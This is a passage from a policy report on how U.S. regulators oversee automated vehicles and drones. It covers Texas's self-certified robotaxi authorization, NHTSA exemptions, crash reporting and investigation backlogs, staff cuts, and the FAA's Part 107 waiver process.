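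A review would probably have missed the software fault. Uber could have written truthfully that its system detected and tracked pedestrians. An official would have had to study the design closely, or know exactly what to ask, to learn that the system ignored a pedestrian's past positions whenever it changed the pedestrian's label. A track test could have exposed the fault. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organization, later sent a dummy with a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. It would have been sensible to require the same test of Uber's system before granting a permit, since Uber's operators routinely met people crossing mid-block.

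Most of the faults that a review could have caught concerned how Uber managed its drivers and cars. Finding them would have required someone who had run safety for a trucking company or an airline, rather than a software engineer. Uber hired a manager with an aviation safety background after the crash. A motor vehicle department could afford one such person more easily than a team able to evaluate driving software. No one can know whether that person would have saved the woman in Tempe by asking the right questions, but a second operator or working emergency brakes would have given her a much better chance.

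### The administrators' association and small states

A state with only a few test companies may not be able to justify even one specialist. AAMVA tries to help by writing guidelines that any state can use. In 2014 it formed a 20-member group on automated vehicles, which included specialists in licensing, technology and law enforcement. Soriano (2019) writes in *Autonomous Vehicles* that NHTSA paid for the work on a model state policy, which was meant to reduce the risk of conflicting state rules.

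The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators published the first edition of its guidelines on automated vehicles in May 2018, two months after the Tempe crash, and the fourth in March 2024. They cover permits, vehicle titles, remote drivers, police training and other topics, so a small department does not have to work out each rule from scratch.

The first edition advised states to choose a lead agency and form a committee, but did not tell them to require a safety plan from the company or have the committee review it. The NTSB thought this missing step was the most important one. The 2024 edition recommends a safety plan. A state could follow that edition's advice not to approve the driving system and still examine how a company supervises its test drivers.

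Each state decides whether to adopt AAMVA's guidelines, and AAMVA takes no position on whether states should regulate the technology at all. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. The NTSB cited Arizona, one of the other 29, as proof that a state with rules may not have thorough ones. Arizona's present requirements for driverless cars fall well short of the application that AAMVA recommends. Both the requirements and the guidelines cover a police interaction plan, but Ducey ordered work on the police protocol before the first edition of the guidelines came out. Similar rules are therefore weak evidence that a state adopted the guidelines.

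The 2024 edition puts more emphasis on companies disclosing problems they have had in other states. Such disclosure would not have changed anything in 2016, when Arizona knew about Uber's dispute with California and used it to attract more companies. California did use information from another state after the crash, when it told Uber that any application for a new permit would have to address the Arizona investigations, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

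AAMVA's guidelines give states shared rules, but each state still has to find someone to review the applications. States could share reviewers too, since a company that tests in several states can use much the same safety plan in each. California estimated that outside experts would cost $500,000 a year. If ten states split a contract of that size equally, each would pay $50,000 a year and could still make its own permit decisions.

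## Texas: a new authorization built on company statements

A state with nobody to review driving software can also design a permit that doesn't require a review, as Texas did in 2025. Its Department of Motor Vehicles now authorizes every company that carries passengers or freight in the state without a human driver, and it built the system in less than a year. A company gets the authorization by signing statements about its vehicles, only a few of which the department can confirm.

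### A permit attached to a trucking bill

Until then, a driverless car needed no special permission in Texas. A 2017 law let automated vehicles drive with nobody inside and treated the driving system as the licensed driver, as Gick and Rutter (2021) explained in *Connected and Automated Vehicle Licensing and Registration*, a paper for a state task force. Companies had to register and insure their cars. They could tell the department that a car was automated but did not have to, so the state had no reliable count. The law also barred state agencies and cities from adding their own rules, so the department could not have created a permit.

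Legislators created the permit in 2025 by amending Senate Bill 2807, which was originally meant to let trucking companies install cameras or automatic brakes without turning their independent drivers into employees. The amendment came from an automated vehicle bill by Senator Robert Nichols, according to TxDOT's *CAV Task Force Meeting Notes* (2025). The sponsor's statement of purpose for Senate Bill 2807, reprinted in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of the final law, still deals only with trucking.

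Another bill that session, Bryant's *H.B. No. 5426*, would have required more of companies. It would have put the state's general licensing department, which licenses trades such as electricians and barbers, in charge of the permit. A company would have needed three years of testing on public roads with a human operator. It would then have reported its crashes and driving errors every year and renewed the permit every three years. A clerk could check most of that. The three-year requirement is crude because the bill did not require any particular mileage, so a company could meet it by driving one car around one block. But the state would have learned something from the annual reports about how the cars drove.

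Senate Bill 2807 took effect on September 1, 2025, and gave the motor vehicle department until December 1 to write its rules. The department's board voted in July to publish a draft, and the adopted text is dated September 18. The rules took effect on February 27, 2026. By April 21 the department was accepting applications, and on May 28 it began enforcing the authorization requirement. Operating without an authorization is now a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence.

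The department could work this quickly because it already had a similar process for trucking companies. The application requirements resemble the ones for those companies, according to Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which sets out the rules and the reasons for them. Applicants use the same online system that issues credentials to trucking companies.

The governor's office reviewed three sections of the draft, on applications, updates and signatures, because application requirements can keep competitors out of a market. Gunnels (2025) approved them on September 16 in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, after finding that they followed the statute and that the signature requirement put a minimal burden on applicants. The review did not cover whether the statements would keep dangerous vehicles off the road. The review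 seems to have changed very little. The department sent clearer wording in August, and nobody sent the governor's office a comment. The adopted versions of the three sections differ from the draft mainly in a corrected preposition, some deleted cross-references and two clarifications, one of which the City of Austin prompted.

### What a company states and what the department can check

Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists the statements an applicant must make. The rules do not provide for a road test, an inspection or a review of test results.

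| The company states that | What the department can check |
|---|---|
| Each vehicle can obey Texas traffic law | Nothing before approval; police can ticket the company later |
| Each vehicle has a recording device | Nothing, unless someone inspects the vehicle |
| The driving system complies with federal law | Nothing before approval; federal regulators do not approve vehicles before sale either |
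| The vehicle can reach a safe stop if the driving system fails | Nothing; the company does not have to demonstrate it |
| Each vehicle has a Texas title and registration | The vehicle identification number, against the department's own records |
| Each vehicle has the required insurance | Proof of insurance, which Texas already requires at registration |
| The state police have the company's plan for emergency crews | The plan itself, since the state police post these plans online |

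The first three statements, and those on title and insurance, repeat conditions from the 2017 law. Those on the safe stop and the emergency plan are new. A safe stop matters a great deal in a car with no driver, and it is the hardest item on the list to judge from a signed statement. Pony.ai might have signed such a statement in good faith before its crash in Fremont, because its engineers apparently did not know that a rounding difference could shut down the driving system.

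The department must approve an application once staff have verified that it contains the required statements. The robotaxi company Avride illustrates the possible consequences. NHTSA opened an investigation of its driving system on May 6, 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles. By the end of the month, the company had listed 317 vehicles with the state, Quartz (2026) reported. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because of how they changed lanes.

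A safety monitor sat in the driver's seat in all 16 crashes, so those trips would not have needed the authorization, which covers only driverless operation. But the crashes were relevant to whether Avride was ready to remove its monitors, and Texas law gave the department no way to consider them.

Dallas asked the department to require companies to submit their crash history. Austin wanted to hear about major changes in where the cars could drive, how fast they could go, and whether a person could still steer them. The department replied that the statute gave it no authority to require any of this, and its reading seems correct. But it accepted Austin's request to clarify that a company must report each vehicle it adds.

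### Staff, cost and outside advice

Texas charges nothing for the authorization, which does not expire. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) for the final bill estimated a one-time cost of $195,000 to adapt the department's computer system. It also estimated that about seven appeals a year would cost $75,676 annually, with each taking 52 hours of a judge's time at $207.90 an hour. In an earlier note on Nichols's original bill, the Board assumed that the state could absorb any costs.

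The five-year total is about $519,000, roughly what California's department expected to pay outside experts for one year of study. The Texas estimate includes no money for reviewing applications or investigating the cases that would lead to those seven appeals.

The number and qualifications of the people who work on the authorizations do not appear to be public. Texas DMV's *TxDMV FY 2026 Operating Budget* (2025) gives two totals for full-time posts across the whole agency, 901.3 and 952.0. The agency's Enforcement Division handles complaints about automated vehicles and also investigates car dealers and trucking companies.

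The board created an advisory committee in February 2026, and it first met on June 29, a month after enforcement began. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Advisory Committee Board Meeting* (2026), the transcript of that meeting, lists 24 names on the roll. At least ten of them worked for companies that develop or operate automated vehicles, including Tesla, General Motors and several trucking firms. One of the ten had overseen commercial vehicle enforcement, including automated vehicles, for the California Highway Patrol before he joined Gatik, a trucking company. Other members came from the state police, the transportation department, a school district's police force and the University of Texas.

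The committee can help the department understand the industry. California got an independent check on what companies say from its Berkeley advisers. Texas could get one from the Center for Transportation Research at the University of Texas at Austin, whose representative on the committee described her background as independent evaluation. So far she only advises, and only on subjects that the department or its board raises.

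### Complaints and suspensions

Anyone can report a driverless vehicle to the department online. The department says it is unlikely to act unless the vehicle's operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Texas law defines such an injury as one that creates a substantial risk of death or causes death, serious permanent disfigurement, or lasting loss of the use of a body part.

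Two incidents in Texas show how the threshold might work. In March 2026 a Waymo car in Houston tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction, and in April another drove into floodwater, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first incident would probably qualify, because driving the wrong way could easily cause a head-on collision. The second might, depending on the depth of the water and whether anyone was inside the car. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is a harder case, because the department would need to show that the delay was likely to injure someone seriously. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to incidents of this kind.

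State and local police enforce traffic law. Officers can look up whether a vehicle is authorized, and they give any ticket to the company that holds the authorization. The department decides whether the company keeps it. This division makes sense for a single bad turn or dangerous crash. It works less well when a fleet commits hundreds of minor violations, because police would handle each one separately and the department might consider none of them serious enough to act on.

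When a case meets the threshold, the department sends the company a notice with its evidence and gives it a reasonable period to correct the problem. The company can close the case by fixing the problem, certifying the fix and explaining what it changed. If it doesn't, the department decides whether to suspend or revoke the authorization or restrict how the vehicle operates. The company then has ten days to ask for a review, and the department has ten more to complete it. A suspension can therefore take effect 20 days after the decision, on top of the time allowed for correction. If the company appeals further and no hearing takes place within 60 days, it automatically gets its authorization back.

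Dallas had asked for a way to suspend companies quickly. The department replied that it can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its documents when asked. But if a company's car endangers people, the department must give the company time to correct the fault before suspending it.

Limited access to information is a bigger obstacle than the timetable. If staff suspect a safety problem, they can demand documents within five days, but only the information and statements from the original application. Texas DMV told a carmakers' group that supplying them "should not be difficult or time-consuming" for a responsible company, which is true because the documents contain so little. In a case like Cruise's, where the company held the video of its car dragging a woman, the department could use this power to get a new statement that the car could obey traffic law, but not the video.

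The department also reads the law as regulating each vehicle separately, which works better for worn brakes on one truck than for software shared across a fleet. After a crash, it may be able to name every car in the fleet in one notice, but the company could argue that the evidence concerns only the car that crashed.

### The first six months

The new register soon provided the first official figures for Tesla's fleet. On May 29 Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 42 robotaxis in Texas, almost a year after it launched its service there. Waymo had 577 vehicles, Avride 317, Nuro 47 and Zoox 35, bringing the total for the five companies to 1,018.

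The number of authorized companies is harder to establish. The closest published figure is in Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), where the state police list emergency plans from 16 companies. Filing a plan is only one step towards authorization, so fewer companies may be authorized.

By December 2026 the department had apparently not published how many complaints it had received, and there were no known suspensions, revocations or restrictions. It may have received few serious complaints, or it may have settled cases by letting companies correct the problem. Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, told state senators in August that it was too early to judge the programme and that the department's reviews of complaints would be crucial evidence later. Those reviews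 would be more useful if the department published the reason for each outcome, since a low number of sanctions could mean that the cars are safe or that the threshold for sanctions is high.

Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in early September. A day later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the vehicle met federal rules, according to ABC13 Houston's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). By late November, Tesla had listed 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, including 285 in a single day, but riders had spotted only 518, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

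Texas relies on the company's statement that its driving system complies with federal law. If NHTSA finds a violation, that statement may prove false. State law does not list a false statement as a separate ground for suspension, so the department might first have to ask Tesla for a corrected statement and act only if Tesla failed to provide it.

### Matching a permit to the agency's abilities

There are good reasons for the Texas design. The department already knows how to identify a vehicle, confirm its title and keep track of who operates it, and the authorization mostly requires those tasks. If legislators had required a safety case, as California does, without paying for reviewers, staff would probably have approved arguments they could not evaluate, and the public might have believed that someone had checked the software. Under the Texas system, a named company signs statements about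 its vehicles and receives their tickets, and the state spends very little.

The public may still misunderstand what the authorization means. EVMagz called Tesla's authorization a "significant regulatory milestone", although it also explained that Tesla had certified itself. The department could reduce confusion by stating on its lookup page that it has not tested the vehicles.

A more serious objection is that a light application makes sense only if the agency can catch dangerous companies later, and Texas made the later stages light as well. The department receives no regular reports of crashes or mileage and has to assemble its own evidence before it acts. It must then judge whether a company's explanation of a software fix is adequate, which takes much the same expertise as reviewing an application would have.

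Limited expertise does not explain the lack of crash reports. A department that can't evaluate driving software can still calculate each company's collisions per mile, without an engineer, and notice if one company's rate is five times another's. It would need the legislature's permission to collect the figures.

Legislators also decide how much expertise the department has. If the other four companies still have the fleets they listed in May, those fleets and Tesla's Cybercabs total about 2,080 vehicles. A yearly fee of $100 per vehicle would raise about $208,000, which is more than a senior transportation engineer earns in California. One engineer could read the explanations that companies submit after a dangerous incident and ask for the test results behind them, but could not review every company's software.

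*Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported in June that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. When the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, lawmakers could start by requiring companies to give the department the crash reports they already file with NHTSA and to report their mileage in Texas.

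## The federal vehicle safety agency: exemptions, crash reports and staff cuts

State permit systems rely on NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, for technical work the states cannot do. Texas accepts a company's statement that its driving system complies with federal law and depends on NHTSA to catch false statements. California had NHTSA's findings on Pony.ai's software when it restored the company's permit. NHTSA employs engineers, has a vehicle testing centre and can legally demand documents from manufacturers, so it comes closer than any state to being able to judge driving software. But it also oversees every other vehicle on American roads, and it lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025.

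The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not issue permits to drive. Its nearest equivalent is an exemption, which lets a company sell or operate vehicles that depart from a design standard. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, and it investigates defects, which can lead to a recall.

### Exemptions for cars without steering wheels

Many federal standards are written for cars with human drivers. For example, the braking standard requires a brake pedal, so a robotaxi without one does not comply even if it stops well.

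A manufacturer can apply for a temporary exemption by arguing that compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, that the exemption would help it develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of federal vehicle safety law. Outside hardship cases, an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months and lasts up to two years.

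According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox sought exemptions for its robotaxi from parts of eight federal safety standards, on subjects including wipers, lights, mirrors, brakes and occupant crash protection. It argued that the robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle. Zoox sent nine appendices, and NHTSA then asked for more about the vehicle's design, driving system and operations. The public can read redacted versions.

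NHTSA decided this application faster than the two earlier ones that are most like it.

| Vehicle | Applied | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro's R2 delivery vehicle | October 2018 | Granted February 2020 | About 15 months |
| General Motors' Cruise Origin robotaxi | February 2022 | No decision before the company shelved the vehicle in July 2024 | 29 months |
| Zoox's robotaxi | August 22, 2025 | Granted July 31, 2026 | 343 days |

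Nuro's vehicle should have been the easiest to assess, since it carried only goods and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. The Origin carried people and had no steering wheel. The Cruise crash of October 2023 may have made NHTSA more cautious about the Origin, but the agency had held the petition for about 20 months by then.

In June 2025 NHTSA said it would speed up exemption reviews, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Zoox applied two months later for a more complicated vehicle than Nuro's and waited about four months less than Nuro had. More than half of Zoox's wait, 201 days, came before NHTSA asked for public comments.

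The improvement is real, but Zoox's case may make the new process look better than it is, because NHTSA already knew the vehicle when Zoox applied for commercial service. Zoox had originally certified the robotaxi itself, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification in 2023. In August 2025, before the commercial application, NHTSA gave Zoox a demonstration exemption under a programme that the agency said had previously admitted only foreign vehicles. It sent its letter on that exemption as part of the 2023 inquiry. The only other automated vehicle application that NHTSA mentioned in July 2026 came from Robomart, and the agency was still reviewing it.

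### What the Zoox exemption covers

NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately, according to a Reuters interview in Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA seems to have based its finding of equal safety mainly on the equipment that the standards regulate, and it is handling the driving software through conditions.

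Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, and it cannot sell the vehicles to the public. Under the terms that NHTSA (2026) published, the agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures. This resembles California's staged permits. NHTSA will have to decide repeatedly whether the software has improved enough, which requires staff who can evaluate the software.

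The conditions apply only because Zoox's vehicle lacks a steering wheel and pedals. A company that puts the same software in a conventional car needs no exemption, so it avoids the closest federal oversight of driving software. Both companies still need any permits that states require. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox was working with regulators in Nevada and California to qualify to offer paid rides.

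NHTSA is rewriting the design standards so that exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Companies would no longer have to spend a year seeking exemptions from requirements such as windshield wipers. But the change would also remove the conditions that come with an exemption. The natural replacement for those conditions is a standard for how well the software drives, which is further away. NHTSA is paying $5 million for a three-year project to gather data for one. If the design standards change first, a new robotaxi without manual controls could go into service without having to meet either an exemption's conditions or a driving standard.

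### Tesla's Cybercab and the cost of applying

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complies with existing standards, rather than waiting for new ones or applying for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 Cybercabs in September 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026).

NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to an automated vehicle. A rule about how a mirror must perform could mean that every car needs a mirror, or it could cover only cars that have one. The agency says the existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla and the administration both want to remove these barriers but may disagree about how fast.

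Zoox waited 11 months for its exemption and accepted a cap, extra reports and continuing review. If Tesla's certification stands, Tesla will have avoided all of that, and few other companies would apply for an exemption.

### What companies report after a crash

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, or driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which the agency filed to extend the order, describes the current rules and the reasons for them.

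A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something.

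The rules were stricter until June 2025. Companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and ten days to send an update. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even when they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

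The amendment eased the order but did not repeal it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes some public speculation that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up "often did not occur for several days". It added that most companies contact the agency directly after a notable crash.

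A one-day deadline does little good if nobody reads the report until the following week, but NHTSA could have kept the deadline for deaths and serious injuries and had someone read those few reports at once. Relying on companies to call is riskier, since federal regulators had penalized Cruise over its reports on the 2023 crash.

Companies also miss the reporting deadlines. According to Shepardson (2025), in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2025 because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on October 10 in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla sent its first answers on November 21, three months after the inquiry began, along with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) for the parts it had marked.

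Secrecy also limits the crash reports. NHTSA publishes summaries without personal details or confidential business information. The order has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash, so an outsider may learn where a car crashed and how badly, but not what the software was doing. The order also does not require mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In June 2026, after a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims, Democratic senator Edward Markey complained in a letter from his office (2026) of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

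### If the federal order lapsed

NHTSA had planned to turn the order into a permanent rule before it expired in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. Instead, it proposed in March to extend the order for three years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive, and kept the requirements as they were.

If a later administration lets the order lapse, California will still receive crash reports in the federal format under its own 2026 rules. Because California uses the same format, companies do not have to describe the same crash in two ways, and researchers could compare new reports with old ones.

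Without federal crash reporting, Arizona and Texas would lose more information than California because they do not require regular crash reports of their own. Of the crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, the California Assembly Transportation Committee attributes 1,352 to California, 435 to Arizona and 237 to Texas. Under state rules alone, no regulator would have received reports of a third of these crashes. NHTSA would also lose most of its routine warning of faults that appear in several states.

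### The work of reading the reports

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates. It assumes that an analyst can screen three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and needs two hours for each of the rest:

9,574 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2) ≈ 6,582 hours.

That is a little over three full-time jobs, at a cost of about $708,000. The estimate may be high, because it assumes 5,425 new crash reports a year for automated driving systems, whereas the California committee counted 927 in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing.

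A state could handle the first screening, in which staff decide which crashes deserve a closer look. Texas, with a few hundred crashes in five years, would need a small fraction of one analyst's time for it. But the estimate doesn't cover the closer look itself, with which NHTSA has had the most trouble.

### Investigations that miss their deadlines

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation normally begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it aims to finish in 120 days. If the problem looks serious, engineers analyse it in more depth and aim to finish in a year. The Transportation Department's inspector general checked 35 of the office's investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021 and found that the office had missed its targets in 33 of them.

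According to DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), preliminary evaluations in the 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 617 days, and engineering analyses for 1,001. Some were still open, so the final averages would be higher. The 2021 evaluations averaged 296 days, but half of the 2021 investigations were still open.

Delay matters more for driving software than for most car parts, such as airbags, which stay the same while engineers study them. A robotaxi company may replace its software many times in 617 days, so investigators could be explaining a fault in a version that no car still runs.

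Staff blamed limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and waiting for manufacturers to answer. They also said managers took time to word rejections of public petitions tactfully. Hiring more people had not by itself solved the problem. The office's investigative and supporting divisions grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it still opened only about 20 preliminary evaluations and engineering analyses a year.

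The office also kept poor records. Required documents were missing from the files of 22 of the 24 investigations from 2018 and 2019 that needed them. In one case the office decided not to investigate because it understood from discussions that a manufacturer would act. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall discussing the issue. A written question and answer would have helped, as it would have in California's dispute with Cruise.

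Many manufacturers recall vehicles after talking informally with the office, so the number of investigations understates its influence. In 2019 the office opened 88 investigations of all types and oversaw 966 recalls. NHTSA agreed with ten of the inspector general's 12 recommendations, partly agreed with another, and proposed an alternative to the last. An audit eight years earlier had already criticized the office's data analysis, staff size and training, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

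Some recent cases have moved faster. Avride recalled its cars about three months after NHTSA began investigating their lane changes. The Cybercab inquiry is an audit query, a different type of case, and the audit queries in the 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 1,053 days. If the Cybercab inquiry stayed open that long, it would last until July 2029, a year after Zoox's exemption expires.

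### The 2025 departures

NHTSA made its first cuts in February 2025, dismissing 4% of its staff, all probationary employees. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Highway safety agency cuts 4% of its staff*, the agency said it was still considerably larger than before it grew by 30% under President Biden. Critics pointed to the loss of almost half of the team overseeing automated vehicle safety, which Ionescu (2025) described in *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous*, summarizing Washington Post reporting.

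Many more people then accepted payments to leave. Burnett's *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules* cited figures given to Congress that showed the agency shrinking from 772 employees to 555. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees. Morrison, then awaiting confirmation, insisted that the agency would not lose oversight capacity.

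NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in 2025, 590 in 2026 and a requested 544 in 2027. The 2027 decrease comes from moving 59 support posts elsewhere in the department, not from further cuts to safety work. But after the drop to 590, the agency's February defence no longer holds. If NHTSA had about 780 people after growing by 30%, it started with about 600, so it is now slightly smaller than before the expansion.

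These totals do not show how many people work on automation. That work is split between the Office of Automation Safety, which handles standards and exemptions, and the Advanced and Emerging Technologies Division, which pursued Tesla's late crash reports. NHTSA does not appear to have published a current headcount or a list of staff qualifications for either.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, said at a hearing that the automation office had at one point been down to four people, according to the committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, said the office "could fit in the McDonald's". Cantwell, who opposed the cuts, did not say how long the office stayed that small. Four people would have needed a great deal of help to review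 exemptions, revise eight design standards and develop the first driving standard. NHTSA completed the Zoox review in 2026, so by then it had either rebuilt the office or borrowed people from other work.

Cantwell also said that NHTSA opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. But the law firm Sidley found in *Open for Business* that the defects office opened 28 investigations between mid-March and the end of November 2025, up from 21 in the same months of 2024. Sidley left out the administration's first two months, when the office opened only one. Cantwell may have counted a narrower category or a different period.

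Neither count shows how long the investigations took or whether staff were thorough enough. The inspector general could check, but DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audits of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026. Repeating the 2023 audit with separate figures for automated driving would help states judge how much they can leave to the federal government.

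## The Federal Aviation Administration and drone approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received more than 800,000 requests to fly drones in controlled airspace, most of which is near airports, in the year to September 2025. By comparison, NHTSA took 343 days to decide one exemption for Zoox's robotaxi. The FAA had certified aircraft and pilots for decades before commercial drones appeared, so it had expertise that motor vehicle departments lacked, but it had too few staff to judge every drone request individually.

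### From exemptions to a rule for small drones

Federal aviation rules were written for aircraft with a pilot aboard. They required an aircraft to carry its registration papers, for example, which makes little sense for a camera drone weighing a few pounds. In 2012 Congress told the Transportation Department to determine which drones could fly safely while the FAA was still writing general rules. The FAA issued its first approval under Section 333 of that law in 2014, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Commercial operators then applied for exemptions one by one, much as carmakers do for vehicles without brake pedals.

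FAA headquarters granted the exemptions, but local inspectors had to oversee the operators. DOT OIG's *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016) found that field offices often did not know where or when drones would be flying in their areas. Meanwhile, the FAA was receiving more than 100 reports of drone sightings a month, mainly from pilots.

In June 2016 the FAA published Part 107, a general rule for drones under 55 pounds. A business that follows it needs no exemption. The operator or a designated observer must keep the drone in sight, and flights in controlled airspace need authorization from air traffic control. The FAA can waive several of the rule's limits if an applicant shows that a flight would still be safe.

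Businesses soon applied for waivers, and by April 2017 the FAA had received more than 1,000 applications and approved 300, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *DOT Inspector General Reviewing FAA Drone Waiver Process* (2017). General Aviation News (2018) reported that AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, later examined 1,960 waivers from the rule's first two years and found that about 1,800 allowed flying at night. The FAA was therefore making nearly the same decision hundreds of times a year.

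The FAA eventually replaced individual waivers for night flights with a rule. Since April 2021, a pilot who has passed an updated test or training course can fly at night if the drone has an anti-collision light visible for three miles. Flying beyond visual line of sight, meaning farther than the pilot can see the drone, still needs individual approval.

### How the FAA reviews a waiver

A company that wants to inspect a power line with a drone, flying it out of the pilot's sight and close to an airport, needs two approvals from the FAA. It applies for an operational waiver to fly the drone out of sight from Flight Standards, the office that oversees pilots and operators. It applies for an airspace authorization from the Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control. If the company carried packages for pay instead, it would generally need an air carrier certificate, and a drone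 of 55 pounds or more would need an exemption.

For the operational waiver, the company submits an online explanation of the risks and how it will reduce them. A company flying beyond the pilot's sight must also explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Staff do an initial review and can ask for more information. The FAA can grant the waiver if it finds that the flight can be safe under the waiver's terms, so reviewers can attach conditions instead of refusing. The agency tries to decide within 90 days, according to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers*.

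In 2018 six contractors and the equivalent of 12.5 federal employees handled these applications, according to FAA's *Waivers and ATC Authorization in Controlled Airspace under Part 107* (2018). The previous year 4,166 applicants had submitted an average of 1.3 applications each, or about 5,400 in total. That is 293 per person, slightly more than one every working day. A reviewer could manage that pace for night flights over empty fields, but would have little time to study a new system for detecting aircraft.

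The FAA has also added a separate route, the Section 927 waiver, which requires much more paperwork. Applicants send their operations and maintenance manuals, training programme, flight history and a safety risk analysis. According to the FAA's website, staff first decide whether the request belongs in this process, then carry out a safety review.

### Denials, delays and missing explanations

The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the waiver system between May 2017 and September 2018. Its report, *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), found that Flight Standards had turned down 73% of requests for operational waivers, such as those to fly over people or beyond the operator's sight. Requests to fly in airspace with other aircraft had piled up.

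The auditors linked the 73% denial rate to the FAA's difficulty getting enough information from applicants, managing the number of requests, and explaining decisions, rather than to strict safety reviews. Applicants who don't know why the FAA refused them can only guess what to change, and any new application joins the same queue. The auditors also warned that slow answers could lead more operators to fly without permission.

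The FAA knew little about what happened after it granted a waiver. It had inspected few operators for compliance with their waivers' terms, and its inspectors had limited access to data on operators and risks. One of the audit's eight recommendations was that the FAA tell its field offices how to identify operators with waivers. The inspector general had described a similar problem in 2016, before most of those waivers existed.

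Auditors also wanted the FAA to inspect a sample of commercial operators for two years and use the results to decide what to inspect next. The FAA did not agree to the two-year sample but promised to add drone oversight to its national inspection plans, according to Unmanned Aerial's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions*. The inspector general accepted that as meeting the recommendation's intent.

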